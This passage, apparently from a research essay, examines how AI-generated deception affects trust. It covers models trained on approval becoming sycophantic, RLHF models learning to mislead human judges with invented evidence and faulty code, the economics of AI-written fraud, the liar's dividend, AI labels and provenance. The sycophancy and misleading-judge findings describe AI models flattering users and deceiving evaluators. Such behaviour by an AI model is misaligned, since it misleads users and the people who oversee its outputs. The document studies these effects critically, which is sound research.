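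The original model told about 34 per cent of the posters at fault that they had done nothing wrong. That share rose by 3 or 4 points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of approval-seeking users in training. The model also cleared more of the posters who were blameless. In signal detection terms, it could tell the two groups apart as well as before (its discrimination), but its threshold for taking the user's side fell.

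Asking for the truth did not protect wary users. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the writer was in the wrong. Across the six main training runs, the model's tendency to tell people at fault that they were not in the wrong rose by 11 points for posts with this request and by 13 points for posts without it, too small a difference to show that asking helped. When the simulated users stated their wishes during training, the model learned to target those who wanted approval, much as in the earlier study, and sided with nearly all of them, whether or not they were at fault.

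Training models on human approval may also make their wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After the models were trained, the judges accepted about 65 to 70 per cent of the wrong answers about the passages, up from 41 to 47 per cent, and 48 per cent of the faulty programs, up from 30 per cent. The models had hardly become more accurate, but they had become better at inventing supporting evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

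Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who also worked on the Williams study, reported serious faults in the training set-up. It cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The program that scored the answers had no access to the passages, so the model could raise its score only by sounding right. The researchers repaired and reran only one version, with a newer model, and training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

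They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. The original result now supports only the narrower claim that a model becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate if neither it nor its judge can find the right answer. Users create similar conditions when they rate answers to questions they can't check.

Other research supports a limited version of the concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. In a test set in a marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined three large collections of human ratings, found that people preferred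 the more approving answer only somewhat more than half the time. Their preference was often strongest where agreeing was right. As of late 2026, the evidence does not show that human approval always teaches models to flatter. The danger is greatest when raters can't check the answers or when many of them want reassurance more than accuracy.

### When sending still pays

Fraudsters can also ignore what people have learned and send more messages. Sending still pays as long as the success rate *p* is above *c*/*v*, the cost of a message divided by the gain from a success. The profit from *N* messages is

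*N* × (*p* × *v* − *c*).

A fraudster has reason to send as many messages as possible while the success rate is high enough for each one to add to the profit. Once the rate falls too low, sending more only increases the loss.

The invented figures below compare a fraudster who sends hand-written messages to trusting people with one who sends AI-written messages to people who have become much warier. Both spend $1,000 on messages, and each success brings in $500.

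| | By hand, before people grow wary | By AI, after people grow wary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $2 | $0.02 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| Messages sent | 500 | 50,000 |
| Victims | 5 | 25 |
| Money taken | $2,500 | $12,500 |

Each message in the second column is a twentieth as likely to work, but there are five times as many victims because each message costs a hundredth as much. With a fixed budget, the number of victims is the budget multiplied by *p*/*c*, so it rises whenever the cost per message falls by a larger factor than the success rate.

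People's learning would have been enough to end the older fraud, which relied on hand-written messages. Each message costs $2 and, at a success rate of 0.05 per cent, brings in 25 cents on average. For caution alone to make AI-written messages unprofitable, people would have to fall for fewer than one in 25,000.

Actual AI prices suggest that two cents is not unreasonably low. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that OpenAI charged $2.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read by its GPT-5.4 model, and 75 cents per million for a smaller version. At the higher price, reading 1,500 words would cost about half a cent, and writing the message would cost extra.

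Other costs are harder to reduce. If the 50,000 messages brought 500 replies and someone spent $30 worth of time on each, the replies would cost $15,000 to handle, more than the victims paid. The fraud would be profitable again if software could handle each reply for $1. But Herley points out that criminals who steal bank passwords by the million still have to recruit people to move the money out of the accounts. AI that writes well does not remove that obstacle.

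Filters can also make a fraud unprofitable. If a filter stopped 96 per cent of the AI-written messages, as in the earlier example of phishing emails, 2,000 would get through. At the same success rate, the sender would deceive one person, and the $500 gained would not cover the $1,000 spent on sending. The effects of human caution and filters multiply, so wariness too weak to stop a cheap fraud on its own may be enough with a good filter.

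### Companies that need customers to return

A fraudster who empties someone's account seldom needs that person's trust again, but a company that sells an AI assistant usually hopes to keep its customers for years. A misleading answer costs the company *q* × *L* on average, where *q* is the chance that the user finds out and leaves because of it, and *L* is the income that user would otherwise have brought in.

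Suppose, again with invented figures, that a subscriber would have paid $20 a month for two more years, so *L* is $480. If users discover one in every 1,000 misleading answers, and one in ten of those users cancels, each misleading answer costs the company about 5 cents on average, and a million a day would cost it $48,000. The anonymous fraudster loses no such revenue, because their *L* is zero.

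This is the best reason to expect that lost trust will reduce deception by assistants even if it doesn't reduce fraud. A company can also respond to lost trust quickly by withdrawing a model update, whereas nobody can withdraw every copy of a successful scam. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that had made the model excessively flattering.

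But the incentive works only if users find out. In the adviser experiments, people who got no feedback relied on an AI that was always wrong as much as on one that was always right. When users get no feedback on an answer, *q* is close to zero. Competition for repeat customers should therefore improve an assistant's computer code, which fails visibly when it is wrong, more than its account of a historical event.

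Repeat business can even reward deception if users enjoy it. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, and this seems to extend to more harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that users rated conversations favourably even when these could disempower them. The ratings covered whole conversations and can't show how users would have rated different answers, or how they felt about the advice months later. But a company that trained its assistant on such ratings would strengthen behaviour that might eventually drive customers away.

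Some users withdraw when they notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. They may have kept paying, in which case their loss of trust would not have reduced the company's income. Many users in the same discussions believed the company had deliberately made the chatbot flattering to keep people coming back.

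Customers who want frankness also need a franker model to switch to. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested six publicly released models that developers had trained to be empathetic. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six were more likely than the models they were built from to say those people were not at fault. A customer who switched from one of these five to another would have gained little.

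Even a company that wants to protect its reputation may not notice the problem in time. In the same study, most of the trained models showed little or no change on standard tests of flattery and empathy, while their approval of people at fault rose by 6 to 25 percentage points. The researchers detected this rise because they already knew which posters were in the wrong and looked at those cases separately, but a company that tracked only customer satisfaction would have missed it.

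## What happens to honest sources

A fraudster can rewrite a message that people no longer believe, but a photographer whose genuine photograph is doubted can't make it more genuine. If people react to AI fakes by doubting everything that looks similar, honest sources lose their audience too. The warning experiments and the studies of cleaner wrasse both found this kind of spillover. It is harder to measure in everyday life because people reject true reports for many reasons unrelated to AI.

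### Genuine recordings called fake

Days after the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, although later verification showed it was authentic. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the English lettering on his blanket was garbled, which is common on mass-produced textiles. The blurred newspaper in the McConnell photograph misled people in the same way.

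AI added to a distrust that Iranians already had. Alimardani and Rigot trace much of it to decades of lies by Iran's government. During the attacks of June 2025, some people assumed that the state was inventing or exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves.

In Sudan, people dismissed genuine footage as AI even though AI fakes were still fairly rare there. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a rumour that army supporters spread early in the war that began in April 2023. They claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that videos showing him alive were fake. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and 47.4 per cent disbelieved the video or were unsure about it. Some of them may have thought it showed a double or a twin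 rather than an AI fake, since those stories also circulated.

In mimicry theory, receivers become cautious because mimics are common or harmful. The Sudanese viewers, however, became suspicious mainly because of a rumour that many of them wanted to believe. When distrust arises this way, trust in genuine recordings may not recover even if the number of fakes falls.

People did not accept every claim of AI fakery. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of him. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and 1.9 per cent expressed belief in it. Many commenters said that the recording contained inside jokes and overlapping voices that AI could not yet imitate. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes weaker as the software improves.

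Most of the popular replies to an actual fake, a cloned recording of the army's commander, also expressed distrust. But only about 10 per cent of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI, while 37 per cent concerned the person who posted it. The most-liked comments on X don't represent the Sudanese public, but they suggest that people relied more on their opinion of the source than on any skill at spotting fakes.

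### Does calling the evidence fake work?

Ardol called a genuine recording fake in an attempt to benefit from the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether this dividend exists. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement from the politician falsely calling the story misinformation, while others saw no response.

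When the scandal was reported in writing, the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In one experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable. When participants had seen the scandal on video, the false claim worked in only one of four tests, in November 2022, just after an election, and only when the politician also blamed political opponents.

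The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, so the damage was limited to the particular report. Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much harder to make than it is now. People who have since seen many good fakes may be more likely to doubt a genuine video.

A later experiment gives some support for this. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale, they rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video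 had been manipulated.

The comparison with an apology probably exaggerates the liar's dividend, because apologising concedes the accusation. Doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Much of the rest may be the penalty for admitting to being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues ran the study in early 2024 and had no condition in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show whether the dividend for video has grown since the American experiments.

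### The penalty for an AI label

Honest sources also use AI, and those that disclose it can lose credibility. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered participants' ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and written by a person or a machine. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision, which would be unfair to a newsroom that uses AI to shorten a reporter's text.

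Later studies suggest that the penalty affects how people rate a text more than what they do with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label reduced both a text's perceived accuracy and interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change support for that policy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, which used data from 2024, found that policy messages were about equally persuasive with and without a label. *From AI labels to trust* reports that labelled AI videos seemed less authentic, but that the labels had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share.

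These results are mildly reassuring for honest sources, since a label may reduce their credibility somewhat without reducing their influence. But they also mean that labels do little to protect people from misleading messages. The evidence on news is still limited. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of disclosure, many of which tested it together with other cues.

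People who disclose AI use can also lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. Deceivers were already unlikely to disclose AI use, and this loss of trust gives honest users a reason not to disclose it either.

Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. LeeYouk describes research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims that accompanied the images. The labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with labelled images and accept more false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants apparently took the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

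### When a whole channel loses value

When a phone shows only an unfamiliar number, its owner can barely tell before answering whether the call is worth taking, so they have to answer nearly all such calls or nearly none. When enough of them are scams or sales calls, many people stop answering. Each scam call is then less likely to work, but a hospital calling from an unlisted line with test results can't reach these people either. Voicemail helps because they can listen to the message and call back on a number they already trust.

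Job applications are a better-documented case. On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks, applicants name a price and write a short letter. Tailoring the letter to the job used to take time and was easier for able workers, so a well-tailored letter was a sign of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the site and found that, before AI writing tools were common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26.

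AI lets an applicant produce such a letter without studying the job. The letter may contain no false statement, but it can lead the employer to believe that the applicant put effort into it. Careless applicants who use AI are then mimicking careful ones. Galdin and Silbert found that once the tools had spread, employers were much less willing to pay for a tailored letter, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job.

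In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a button that writes cover letters for them. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers couldn't see who had used the button, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Some of those applicants may have used other AI tools, but people who wrote their own letters also lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

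The correlation fell within the first month for these employers, and fell further among those who had recently hired on the site. Employers learned to rely less on letters but not to recognise which ones showed real effort. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, AI likewise reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 per cent.

Careful writers can gain if receivers can tell which work is theirs. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. On Freelancer.com, employers had no reliable way to identify those letters.

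### How honest senders leave

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose buyers value a good used car at $10,000 and a bad one, a "lemon", at $4,000. Owners of good cars won't accept less than $8,000. If a quarter of the cars are lemons, an average car is worth $8,500 to a buyer, and the owners of good cars will sell. If half are lemons, the average is $7,000, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons remain on the market.

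Honest senders can leave for the same reason. The earlier calculations with signal detection theory assumed that they keep sending however often receivers reject them. Suppose instead that sending an honest message uses up half the benefit its sender gets if it is accepted, so the sender gives up when receivers accept fewer than half. If, as before, falling for a deceptive message does four times as much harm as accepting an honest one does good, honest senders start to leave once about 29 per cent of messages are deceptive when receivers are poor at telling the two apart (*d* = 1), and at about 96 per cent when receivers are good at it (*d* = 3). Every departure raises the deceptive share and makes receivers stricter with the honest senders who remain.

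Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, thinks fakes make up about half of the online material that reaches a wide audience, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If that is roughly right, the share is already high enough to drive out honest senders whose receivers are bad at telling real from fake. But most people get their messages from separate sources they can tell apart, so they can read a newspaper they know and ignore strangers' posts.

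The honest sources most at risk are those with the highest costs. A newspaper has to pay for a photographer to travel to a war, whereas someone who asks an AI system for a picture of the same war pays almost nothing. If readers value the two pictures equally, the photographer will stop working.

Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the freelance market shows a milder version of this process. They used data from before the spread of AI to estimate what would happen if letters revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out to cheaper rivals once they could no longer show their ability. The share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5 per cent, so the market did not collapse.

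The real market has shown less damage so far. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion after the letter-writing tool arrived, so employers had evidently found other ways to choose workers. But the data end five months after the launch, and the totals could have stayed the same even if jobs shifted from abler workers to less able ones.

### Why a trusted newspaper gained readers

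Distrust can also help an honest source if people trust its rivals even less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and some website visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz, and 17,199 people took it.

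The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two quizzes, each with three pairs of pictures. One group had to say which pictures AI had generated. The other saw only real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. People taking the AI quiz answered 28 per cent of questions correctly, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Those taking the other quiz answered 88.4 per cent correctly.

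Those who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every news source in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, two public broadcasters, a tabloid and three social media platforms. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

The fall in trust was small, though Campante and colleagues (2025) put it at 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract published through the National Bureau of Economic Research and at 0.05 in their slides from July 2026. The detailed results in the slides may explain the difference. Trust in each source fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, but average trust across all the sources fell by about 0.09, because an average varies less from person to person than trust in a single source.

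The researchers could link the answers of about 6,000 of these readers to their newspaper accounts. Over the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than the other group. The difference shrank over the following weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after the first five days. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news, not to sport.

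The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of people who had cancelled was about one third lower in the AI-quiz group than in the other group. Few people in either group cancelled, so this means roughly 37 fewer cancellations among about 3,100 people. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true gain in retention could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a gain in the middle of that range would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

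Campante and colleagues report that, among people who took the quiz about countries, those who found it hard did not visit more or cancel less than the others. This makes it less likely that the results arose because a hard quiz is more interesting than an easy one, though the researchers did not assign difficulty at random.

In their own explanation, each news source is a noisy signal of the truth, and readers prefer sources with less noise. AI fakes would add the same amount of noise, Δ, to every source, but a good newspaper can filter some of it out, so its noise rises by only *α* × Δ, where *α* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a newspaper starts with a noise level of 1 and a social media feed with 3, and AI adds 2. If the newspaper filters out three quarters of that, its noise rises to 1.5 while the feed's rises to 5. Readers then have good reason to trust the newspaper a little less than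 before, but more reason to read it, because its lead over the feed has grown from 2 to 3.5.

If the newspaper filtered out nothing, its noise would rise to 3 and its lead would stay at 2. Readers would get less from both sources and might give up on news. An honest source therefore gains only if it limits the new noise well enough, and better than its rivals do. An honest source can still fail to do this, as the news agencies did when they passed on AI-manipulated pictures from Iran.

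These results may not apply to most honest sources. About 94 per cent of the quiz-takers already subscribed to the newspaper, and they rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. Light readers visited no more often after the AI quiz. The experiment can't show whether distrust would lead anyone to a newspaper they didn't already read, and it gives no reason to think that an unknown witness who posts a genuine video would benefit. The quiz also came from the newspaper, so it may have reminded readers of what they were paying for.

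A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between the two groups. The estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original one. But the survey used a different sample, so it can't show whether the first readers' concern had faded.

The same team began a much larger trial in September 2025. Its public registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers in three groups. One group received an article with a quiz that teaches readers to spot fake videos, another received an unrelated article, and the third received nothing. Neither the entry nor the slides from July 2026 give results. The trial should show whether training brings readers back as effectively as alarm does, but it too includes only people on the newspaper's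 mailing list.

### What sets honest senders apart

Reputation helped the newspaper, and employers on Freelancer.com also began to rely on it more. After the letter-writing tool arrived, the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and a reply from the employer rose by 22 per cent. The score depends on past reviews, which are harder to fake than a letter. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability between workers, so employers were replacing a good indicator of ability with a poor one. Most of the harm falls on newcomers, because they have no past reviews.

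Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests giving applicants a live interview or test, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. A newcomer could then show ability without a track record. These methods take time for both employers and applicants, and an employer who receives about 60 applications within minutes can't test everyone.

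Proof of identity helps only if the receiver has a reason to trust the person identified. A news presenter posted the cloned recording in Sudan on X under his own name. Many commenters rejected it because they distrusted him, and they might have rejected a genuine recording from him too. None of these studies tested proof of identity by itself. Proving identity can also be a burden for people without an institution behind them. Saeed Ismail, for example, spent hours arguing that he was real.

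A camera or editing program can attach a provenance record to a picture, which is a cryptographically signed note of the picture's origin and edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses probability to show how such records affect the liar's dividend. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recordings are genuine, that nobody can forge a signature, and that detection software catches half of the 100 fakes without flagging anything genuine.

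| Genuine recordings with a signature | Unsigned genuine recordings | Undetected fakes | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| 80% | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| 95% | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The liar's dividend is the chance that a recording which passed the software is still a fake. It disappears for signed recordings, but for unsigned ones it rises from 5 to 53 per cent as signing becomes normal, although the number of fakes hasn't changed. News organisations with modern cameras would gain, while a bystander with an old phone or a witness afraid of being traced would be worse off.

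In practice, the records often get lost. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled only 61 per cent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and often stripped out those signals. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk areas carried a platform's label. A screenshot can also separate a picture from its record, and even an intact signature doesn't prove that the caption is true.

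LeeYouk built a system in which creators describe how they used AI and build up a public history of disclosure, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Viewers consulted the histories, but they did not consistently trust what a picture showed even when they approved of its creator's disclosure. Creators do the extra work, and they have little evidence from this small test that viewers will reward it.

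The evidence for independent checking is stronger. In another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, fact-checking could eliminate what a politician gained by falsely claiming misinformation. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake scandal videos seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, and that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

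The person who makes checking necessary seldom has to do it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might respond to a genuine video of an unlawful order by saying that someone had cloned the voice. The prosecution may need months of work with forensic experts and witnesses to answer that one-sentence claim, which can help the defence even if the judges finally reject it.
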